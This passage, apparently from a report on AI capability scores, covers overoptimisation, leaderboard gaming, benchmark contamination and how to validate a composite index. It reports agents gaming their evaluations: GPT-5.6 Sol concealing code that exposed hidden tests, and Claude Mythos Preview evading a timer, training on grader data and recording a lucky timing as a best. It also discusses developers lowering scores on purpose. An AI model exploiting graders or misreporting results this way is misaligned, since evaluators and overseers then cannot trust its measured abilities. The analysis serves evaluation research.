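Developers commonly penalise a model for moving far from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when the errors in the ratings are heavy-tailed. The model can then raise its average rating without moving far by answering as before almost all the time and, very rarely, giving an answer that is enormously overrated. However, the two reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed ratings. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw quality decline because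 the features that inflated the proxy's ratings also made answers worse.

The original experiment left open how the amount of preference data limits the useful amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. They trained newer proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks a loss. More data helps slowly, since doubling the limit that the data set would mean going from 1,000 comparisons to about a trillion.

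These experiments don't show how far a developer can safely optimise an agent for the ECI or the AAI-Index, because a learned judge has its own weaknesses and the gold models were only stand-ins for people. The experiments are more directly relevant to capacity scores that use AI models as graders.

### When optimising a score still helps

In most of these models and experiments, optimising the proxy improves the target over some range. Defenders of capacity scores can reasonably argue that ordinary use stays within that range. Students who prepare for a broad exam usually learn the subject, and a developer who works on hundreds of varied tasks may well build a better agent. Without the score, the buyer in the first example would also have to choose at random and would lose the whole gain of 1.77.

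This argument requires that large errors are rare compared with large differences in capacity, and that they do not favour bad agents. It also requires that optimisation pressure is modest relative to the evidence behind the score. A buyer who picks once from a dozen existing agents applies much less pressure than a developer who compares thousands of training runs on the same index, so an index that is good enough for the buyer may mislead the developer.

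The qualities the score leaves out also have to hold steady or improve as the measured ones improve. If the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can leave the missing attributes untouched, and its objective matches people's preferences over the others, every gain on the objective is a real gain. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task can even increase effort on another if doing the first makes the second easier.

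If AI models have the single deep ability that Epoch AI describes as one possibility, raising that ability to improve the score would also improve work that no test covers. The score could still separate from the ability it is meant to measure, because training an agent in the answer format might be an easier way to raise the score.

Builders can also revise the score as agents change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a partial objective gives real improvement over short distances if it covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, and if the machine gives up other attributes only when this serves the objective. People then have to update the objective before the priorities change. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy k times along the way would add βd log k to the final gold rating, assuming α and β stay the same in every round, but they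 did not test this. Revising a capacity score creates a problem that reward models mostly avoid, because each time the builder replaces components or changes weights, scores from before and after become harder to compare. A fixed index is better for tracking progress over several years, but developers also have those years to learn how to raise it.

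## Evidence that AI scores have been distorted by optimisation

Several of the best-known AI scores have already become less accurate measures of what people think they measure. The documented distortions range from a few points on a leaderboard to a more than twentyfold change in an agent's time horizon. A developer might also prefer to keep one newer kind of score low.

### Choosing which model to submit

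Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into ratings that work much like chess ratings. By 2025, companies were announcing when their models ranked first there.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They also sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and identified the company behind each anonymous entry. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, just before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Companies could test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper's conference version adds that Meta then published one model, which took second place. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its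 own models, and they disclose this.

Picking the highest of several noisy ratings favours a lucky variant, but Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much this raises the rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, describes a simulation in its text in which 20 variants raise the best rating by about 50 points, but a summary in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the spread between variants was chosen arbitrarily. The paper's two figures do imply very different spreads, with standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

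A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. After 1,000 votes, the minimum LMArena accepts, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Identical copies would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Luck is a less likely explanation for that gap, although Singh and colleagues say they were showing the extremes.

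LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. This is reasonable if the company's customers prefer the same things as the site's voters. Collecting new votes reduces the effect of luck, but a variant that wins because its style appeals to these voters will keep winning. After the Llama 4 launch, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that people could download.

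Companies can also train on the requests that Arena's users make. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of voters. Singh and colleagues note that the ArenaHard and Arena rankings correlate at 98.6%, but that might not hold for a model trained to do well on one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model's Arena rating would rise, though training to the test would produce the same pattern of a large gain on one kind of request and little gain elsewhere.

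The site has changed some of its rules. LMArena (2025) marks the rating of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and lists the models it has retired. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that offers early access on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. However, a later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and withdraw them without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawals and a limit on the number of variants tested at a time, such as three. The new rules deal fairly well with ratings that are high by luck and with swapped models, but a company can still choose the variant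 that voters like best.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

Contamination, where a model saw test questions or answers during training, usually raises scores. Broken tests can lower scores by rejecting correct answers or raise them by accepting incomplete ones. OpenAI found both contamination and broken tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it had filtered from an older set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked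 for features that nobody had asked for.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The real share of broken tasks could be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. An audit like that is good at finding tests that are too strict but will mostly miss tests that are too lenient. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, which suggests that many tests are too lenient.

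OpenAI first noticed contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the detail that a later release of the software had introduced this parameter.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to see whether they could recall details they had not been given. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI reports that models did better on problems they had seen, but it doesn't say what share of tasks had leaked or how many points those tasks were worth. The 31 surprising successes amount to 6.2 points, a rough indication of how much leaked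 tasks may have raised GPT-5.2's score.

When a benchmark has faulty tests and some agents have memorised its answers, a weaker agent can outscore a stronger one. Suppose the tests for 16 of 100 tasks reject correct solutions. An agent that can solve 90% of the tasks without remembered answers will score about 76. Another can solve only 85% this way but remembers the expected answers to eight of the broken tasks, so it scores about 79. The weaker agent ranks higher because its remembered answers pass tests that reject the stronger agent's correct solutions.

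OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination and no model could recite a complete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for two further reviews. In one, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

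Most of these faults lower scores, but tests that let incomplete work pass raise them. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the researchers using agents did so in 4.1%. Apart from those tasks, at least 23% of the benchmark had faults that should work against a good solution. Yet the model with the best score, 80.3%, failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of that 23%. It may have guessed what the tests required or found an existing solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

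### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent that can run code sometimes has access to the system that grades it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

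METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a weakness. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it avoided. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for such a strong model. The usual rule also depends on catching the cheating, because an exploit that nobody notices counts as a success.

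The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly 4.6 doublings. Epoch AI roughly equates a doubling with five ECI points, so the difference would be 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The ranking also depends on the treatment. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a value of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

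METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other OpenAI benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be part of the problem. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

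Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described it in the system card, the report published with the model. In a task that scored how much an agent could speed up a training program, Mythos Preview moved the computation to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such trials from the scores. The model also selected lucky results itself. In ordinary work, it once ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a faster timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best while noting that the stable median was about 7.58.

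Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### When a low score is the better result

A score can also trigger obligations, which gives the developer an incentive for its model to score low. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Crossing the threshold would presumably bring further risk assessment and stricter safeguards, which take money and time.

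To look for such a speed-up, Anthropic made its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fits one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the card, gives the slopes for Mythos Preview:

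| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The later line rests on little more than the difference between Opus 4.6 and the next model, Mythos Preview, so the ratio of 4.28 is less alarming than it looks. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

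Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, which can't have happened if progress hasn't sped up. When progress has sped up, the company investigates why. Here it concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. Staff who had worked on the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them little help. In a survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an effect roughly ten times as large, because research also needs computing power.

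A developer in this position benefits from a low ratio and could lower it in several ways without changing the model. It could test the new model with weaker tools or less time, or drop the benchmarks on which the model does best. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year until six months ago, and the new model has added 15 points in the six months since, so the ratio is 2. If weaker tools lowered the new model's score by 3 points, the ratio would fall to 1.6. Tools can have a large effect. On one of Anthropic's tasks, Opus 4.6 made a program 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on chosen tests.

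Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic did any of this, and it published ratios near or above 2 when lower ones would have been more convenient. Anthropic says it uses each model's best-scoring configuration and the benchmarks it already tracks regularly, rather than benchmarks picked for this analysis. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held up. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release, and Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail about the research advances.

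These safeguards make crude manipulation harder, but outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and outsiders can't rerun the index because most of its tests are private. They can sometimes see part of the evidence. For an earlier risk report, METR reviewed some of the company's unpublished monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found the contributions smaller than people had first thought. It checked only these positive claims and didn't look for contributions that staff had overlooked, which it admits introduces some bias.

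Anthropic put Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. The ratio didn't decide the outcome. Relying on judgment protects the decision from a manipulated index, but a judgment is even harder for an outsider to check than a slope. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also put that model below the threshold and wrote that it was not close to substituting for the company's researchers.

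### Fresh questions often give the same ranking

The most direct test for overfitting to a benchmark is to write new questions in the same way as the old ones and test the models again. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and those that did better on the old images generally lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that years of reuse had done little to distort the comparison.

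In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems that match those in GSM8k, a popular benchmark for language models. Some model families consistently scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce the old problems. The leading models scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones, so their high scores came mainly from being able to solve such problems.

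Defenders of benchmark scores can fairly cite both studies. Contamination is easy to demonstrate with a striking example, such as a model that recites a fix word for word, but its effect on the total score may be small. If all models have seen roughly the same leaked material, their ranking can stay the same even though every score is too high.

Both studies came before the current generation of agents, and they tested images and short problems. Newer models have had a weaker kind of check. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the capability results in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic filtered its SWE-bench results for signs of memorisation, and the model's gains held up however strict the filter was. This counts against recited answers as the explanation for the gains. But a filter can remove only the memorisation it detects, and it might not catch a model that remembers a release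 note and works out the fix from there. Anthropic also left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

Fresh questions don't reveal every kind of distortion. An agent that breaks into the grader can do so on new tasks too, and a chatbot trained to please Arena's voters will also please them when they make new requests. A good score on fresh questions can show that a model hasn't merely memorised the test, but the test may still reward something other than the capacity it is meant to measure.

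### How much reaches a composite

Combining many tests limits how much an error in any one of them can distort the total. In a weighted arithmetic mean, an error in one component changes the total in proportion to that component's weight. If one of 41 equally weighted benchmarks is 20 points too high, the total is only about half a point too high. In the AGI score, which has ten equally weighted domains, the same error in one domain would add 2 points.

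In a geometric mean, a false gain on a weak component inflates the total more than a false gain of the same size on a strong one. With ten equally weighted components, falsely raising one score from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total by 1.8%, while falsely raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it by 7.2%.

The ECI has no stated weights, but its fitting procedure gives it some protection against leaks. If a leak raises every model's odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, the procedure treats the benchmark as easier and the capability estimates hardly change. But if the leak helps only one company's models, or mainly the newer ones, the procedure attributes at least part of the gain to capability.

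Averaging works much less well when the same cause distorts many tests. Suppose each of K equally weighted tests has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors correlate at r. The error in the average then has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + (K − 1)r) / K)

If a single score averages 41 tests, each with a standard error of 10 points, its standard error is 1.6 points if the tests' errors are independent and 7.2 points if they correlate at 0.5. Adding more tests of the same kind could never bring the second figure below about 7.1. If the test scores are 10 points too high on average, the single score is also 10 points too high, however many tests there are.

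Leaked answers usually affect one benchmark, or a few that share the same source. An agent that looks for weaknesses in graders can raise its results on every automatically graded component, from programming to mathematics, and these are the tests that builders can most easily add.

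## How to test a capacity score before relying on it

A capacity score that fails one test may still be good enough for some purposes, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know how it failed. The quickest test takes an afternoon of writing, and the longest takes a team months of trying to raise the score.

To see how the tests work, suppose a fictional Office Index rates 40 agents, eight from each of five model families, on 200 tasks. An agent's rating is the plain average of four component scores from 0 to 100, for planning, memory, tool use and error recovery. Agent A leads with 76, and agent B is next with 74.5.

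### Writing down the claim

The builder of the Office Index claims that agents with higher scores complete more clerical jobs, such as paying invoices and booking travel, without human help. Analysts want to use the index to track progress over several years. A company wants to use it to choose between agents A and B. An insurer wants to cover an agent's unsupervised work only if the agent scores at least 70.

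Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also start from the claim. They ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable or a construct, whether the test measured that same thing, and whether the inference depends on a construct. Success at clerical jobs is directly measurable, but the Office Index measures something else, so its builder mainly has to show that the index predicts success. If she claimed that it measures general capacity, she would also need evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. For every claim, Salaudeen and colleagues require evidence that the tasks cover the subject and that the results hold in other settings.

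Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but much weaker evidence of general reasoning ability.

The builder then writes down, before she collects any data, which results would count against her claim:

| What she will check | Result that would count against the index |
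|---|---|
| Repeated runs, other harnesses and other graders | Reliability below 0.8 |
| Other weights, anchors and formulas | The leader comes first in fewer than 90% of them |
| The same abilities in another test format | Scores follow the format more than the ability |
| The same tasks across model families | Equally able agents from different families get different results |
| Success at real jobs | The index adds less than 5 percentage points to the variance that release date explains |
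| Agents with one component changed | Success does not change as the formula predicts |
| A team that tries to raise the score | Less than half of the gain carries over to fresh tasks |

These cut-offs are partly arbitrary. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes 0.8 as the minimum agreement between graders when a score decides whether an agent is deployed, but it describes another of its thresholds as a round-number convention. Fixing the cut-offs in advance stops the builder from explaining away a bad result, though it can't make a weak test informative. A sensible definition of what to measure doesn't automatically produce a working test either, as *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) points out in examining an AI grader for nine dimensions of cognition.

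### Repeating the measurement

The builder runs every agent several times, in several harnesses and with several graders, to find out where the variation in scores comes from. Suppose the 40 scores from a single run have a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. Lasting differences between agents account for 80 of this variance. Another 10 comes from different harnesses suiting different agents, 6 from graders favouring different agents, and 4 from chance. The reliability is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences, or 0.8, which just meets the builder's standard.

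The remaining variance of 20 gives each score a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for A runs from about 67 to 85, so its lead of 1.5 points over B is very weak evidence that A is more capable. More runs would hardly help. With four runs per agent, the variance from chance falls to 1, but the harness and grader still contribute 16, so reliability rises only to 0.82. A builder who used one harness and one grader throughout would calculate a reliability of 0.96, because she would mistake their effects for lasting differences between agents.

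Unreliability also limits how well the index can predict anything else. The builder plans to give each agent 40 clerical jobs and record the share it completes. With so few jobs, luck causes about 30% of the variance in success rates, so their reliability is about 0.7. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of index × reliability of outcome)

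Even if the index measured exactly the ability that the jobs require, we would expect an observed correlation of only about 0.75, the square root of 0.8 × 0.7.

Suppose the builder finds a correlation of 0.70. Dividing by 0.75 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.94, but this correction is rough. With 40 agents, the observed correlation has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.83, and correcting the upper end gives 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also fails if one AI grader judges both the test tasks and the jobs. Its preferences would raise or lower both results together, and the observed correlation could exceed 0.75.

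Changing the grader or the set-up can have large effects. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study that measured how well different ways of grading agents matched human judgments, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. A program that searched for the expected text scored 0.05, a single AI judge scored 0.57, and two people agreed with each other at 0.84. In another study it cites, changing the AI model that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Few benchmarks report this kind of uncertainty. Only 16% of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

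### Changing the weights, anchors and formula

The Office Index gives its four components equal weights. The two leading agents have very different profiles:

| Agent | Planning | Memory | Tool use | Error recovery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 62 | 86 | 64 | 76 |
| B | 74 | 76 | 74 | 74 | 74.5 |

The other 38 agents score lower than B on every component, so only A or B can come first. The builder draws 10,000 random sets of weights, with every combination equally likely, and recalculates the index each time. A stays first in 58% of them, below the 90% she required.

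The type of mean and the anchors can also change the ranking. With a geometric mean, A still leads, by 74.9 to 74.5. With a harmonic mean, which penalises weak components more, B leads by 74.5 to 73.7. If the builder moves the lower anchor for memory from 0 to 40, because even poor agents score that high, B leads by 70.5 to 69.7.

The 58% figure depends partly on which weightings the builder allows. Random weights include some that nobody would defend, such as 90% for planning. A leads under every set of weights that keeps each one between 22.5% and 27.5%. The builder should therefore choose a reasonable range beforehand, explain her choice, and report how often the leader stays first within that range too. She should also report how much the rest of the ranking changes. If the order of the 40 agents under different weights typically correlates at 0.95 with the published order, the weights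 matter for choosing a winner but hardly for telling strong agents from weak ones.

This test measures how much the builder's choices affect the result, but it doesn't identify the right choice. An agent that ranked first under all 10,000 weightings might still do poor clerical work if the score's components left out something important.

### Separating ability from test format

The index tests planning and memory with multiple-choice questions, so a high score on either could reflect skill at answering such questions. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. The builder therefore also tests both abilities with short practical jobs that an AI judge grades. These are the correlations across the 40 agents, with each test's reliability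 in brackets:

| | Planning, multiple choice | Memory, multiple choice | Planning, judged jobs | Memory, judged jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Memory, multiple choice | 0.72 | (0.83) | | |
| Planning, judged jobs | 0.45 | 0.36 | (0.80) | |
| Memory, judged jobs | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.68 | (0.78) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomics, summarises how to read such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest values, as they are here. Tests of the same ability in different formats should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither ability nor format. Here the same-ability correlations are 0.45 and 0.41, and the others are 0.38 and 0.36. But with 40 agents, the 95% interval for 0.45 runs from 0.16 to 0.67, so this small difference is weak evidence.

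Tests of the same ability should also correlate more strongly than tests that share only a format. The index fails this check, since tests of two different abilities in the same format correlate at 0.72 and 0.68. Measurement error doesn't explain the failure, because correcting for it raises the same-ability correlation from 0.45 to 0.55 but also raises the 0.72 to 0.86.

Two of the capacity index's four components seem to largely measure skill at multiple-choice questions. This is a more serious problem than some overlap between planning and memory, which is acceptable in an index of general capacity because agents may well be good at both. Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately and letting models retry, so that a wrongly formatted answer doesn't count as a lack of ability.

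*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies the same reasoning to real scores from 53 models. In one analysis of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (turning down harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis distinguished only between AI judges and all other scoring methods, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

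These benchmarks did not test every concept in every format, so the effects of concept and format are hard to separate fully. The study also didn't remove the general dimension that raises most scores together. Builders who design their own table can include every combination, although a table of two abilities and two formats provides no evidence about any others. Statistical models can estimate the effects of ability and method separately, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, they often fail to reach a solution or to separate the two clearly.

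The study also has a simple check for a single component, which is whether it correlates more with tests of the same trait or with tests of a different one. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the passage states only that they go to the gym together. Models that reason well answer that the passage doesn't give enough information. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The builder of the Office Index could check whether her memory score correlates more with other memory tests or with reading tests.

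### Comparing model families

An index can compare agents from different families fairly only if its tasks work the same way for all of them. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In the reflective model, full invariance means that a task's baseline, its response to ability and the size of its error are the same in every family. *Position* describes this as necessary for comparing populations, and also describes a weaker form in which only the response to ability has to be equal. An index that meets only the weaker form could show how much each family has improved, but not which family is ahead.

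A task has differential item functioning if equally able agents from different families have different chances of passing it. The builder has only eight agents per family, too few to test each task separately, so she looks at groups of similar tasks. One group contains 20 tool-use tasks that require an unusual file format. Among agents that do equally well on the other 180 tasks, those from A's family pass 80% of these 20 tasks and the others pass 60%. Tool use has 50 tasks in all, so this advantage adds 8 points to A's tool-use score and 2 points to its index, which is more than A's lead over B.

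The 20 tasks may still be fair despite this finding. If clerical jobs often involve that file format, A's family has a real advantage that the index should include. The test also cannot detect a bias that favours one family equally on all 200 tasks, because that family looks more able and matching agents by score conceals the bias. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with translated benchmarks. Language affects overall performance, so it is unclear what it would mean for results in two languages to reflect equal ability.

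Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, ran a much larger test on five well-known benchmarks, using openly available models from five families. They used models from half of the publishers to find the half of the questions on which equally able models from different families differed least. Then they scored the other publishers' models on those questions.

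The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversing. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% reversed. Some of these reversals came just from using fewer questions. On four of the benchmarks, comparable random halves reversed 11% to 25% of the close pairs, compared with 31% to 47% for the selected questions. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the random halves reversed as many close pairs as the selected questions did.

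Zheng and Yang found no family that gained consistently across benchmarks. The excess over random halves on the four benchmarks also depended on how they adjusted for ability, falling from 17–29 percentage points to 8–23 with a different statistical model. Their results support using such benchmarks to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between two models with nearly equal scores.

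### Predicting real work

The Office Index correlates at 0.70 with success at clerical jobs, which looks good given the ceiling of about 0.75. But newer agents are also better at clerical jobs, so the builder has to check what the index adds to information that is already available, such as an agent's release date. Variants of one model are not independent cases, so she predicts the success of each family's agents from the results of the other four families.

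| Information used | Variance in success explained |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 49% |
| Release date alone | 60% |
| Release date and index | 64% |
| Release date and a plain average of public benchmarks | 65% |
| All three | 65% |

The index adds 4 percentage points beyond release date and nothing once she includes the plain average. Adding it to release date reduces the typical error in a predicted success rate only from 9.0 to 8.6 percentage points. In an ordinary regression on 40 agents, a gain of this size would barely reach statistical significance. She should run the same comparison with training compute and, as Kearns did, with model size.

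The builder could fairly reply that luck limits every prediction. The success rates have a reliability of 0.7, so information about the agents could explain at most about 70% of the variance in those rates. Release date already explains 60%, and the index explains 4 of the remaining 10 percentage points. Giving each agent more jobs would make the success rates more reliable and show whether the index adds more than this.

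The added information may also be worth more to some users than to others. For example, a company choosing between two agents released in the same week can't use release date to decide. Among agents of the same age, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.32 between the index and success, so the higher-scoring of two agents would do better about 60% of the time. That is better than chance, but a week's trial of both agents would probably be more informative. All these results apply only to the kinds of job in the study and to agents like those the builder tested.

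### Changing a component

A score that predicts success may still be a bad guide to improving an agent. In the Office Index, raising memory by 20 points raises the total by 5, whatever the agent's other scores. Across the 40 agents, each point on the index goes with one more percentage point of jobs completed. If the formula describes how competence works, raising any agent's memory by 20 points should therefore raise its success rate by 5 percentage points.

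The builder installs a better memory store in ten agents and gives each one 400 jobs before the change and 400 after it. Their memory scores rise by 20, and their success rates rise by an average of 5 points, as the formula predicted. But the five agents that plan well gain 9 points each, while the five that plan badly gain 1 point each. The standard error of each group's average is about 1.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The formula predicts the average gain correctly but is wrong for nearly every agent, because memory seems to help only agents that can plan.

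The tester should also tell some agents to write longer notes, to check whether this raises their memory scores without improving their work. Like an ablation, this experiment tests only the change the tester makes. A different memory store might work better, but a new store may also slow the agent down or change its costs.

### Paying a team to raise the score

All these results come from agents whose developers had no reason to care about the Office Index. To find out what would happen if they did, the builder first writes a second set of tasks by the same method as the public ones and keeps it secret. She then hires a team, gives them one agent and three months to raise its score, and pays a bonus for every point gained on the public tasks.

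| Measure | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index on public tasks | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Index on fresh tasks | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| Clerical jobs completed | 55% | 56% | 1 |

Only 4 of the 12 points carry over to fresh tasks, so the distortion is 8 points, or two thirds of the gain. Comparing the two rises, instead of the final scores of 72 and 62, accounts for the fresh tasks being slightly harder from the start. The jobs are a further check, because some tricks also work on fresh tasks. Even with 5,000 jobs before and after, the figure for the jobs has a 95% interval of about 2 points either way, but it is still below the 4 points expected from the fresh tasks.

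The builder should ask the team to record its methods, since leaked answers and exploited graders need different fixes. She should also test the agent every few weeks. If the fresh score stops rising after the first month but the public score doesn't, she learns roughly how much optimisation the index can withstand.

The eight-point distortion is an estimate for one team with one budget. A large company with years to prepare could distort the score more, as developers have already done with some public benchmarks, and a developer who mainly wants to please customers might distort it less. But eight points is more than five times A's lead over B.

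### How errors at different stages combine

An evaluation can have several of these faults at once, and *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a rule for combining them. It divides the testing of an agent into generating the tasks (V₁), simulating users or surroundings (V₂) and judging the results (V₃), and gives each stage a validity from 0 to 1. The overall validity is then at most

V₁ × V₂ × V₃

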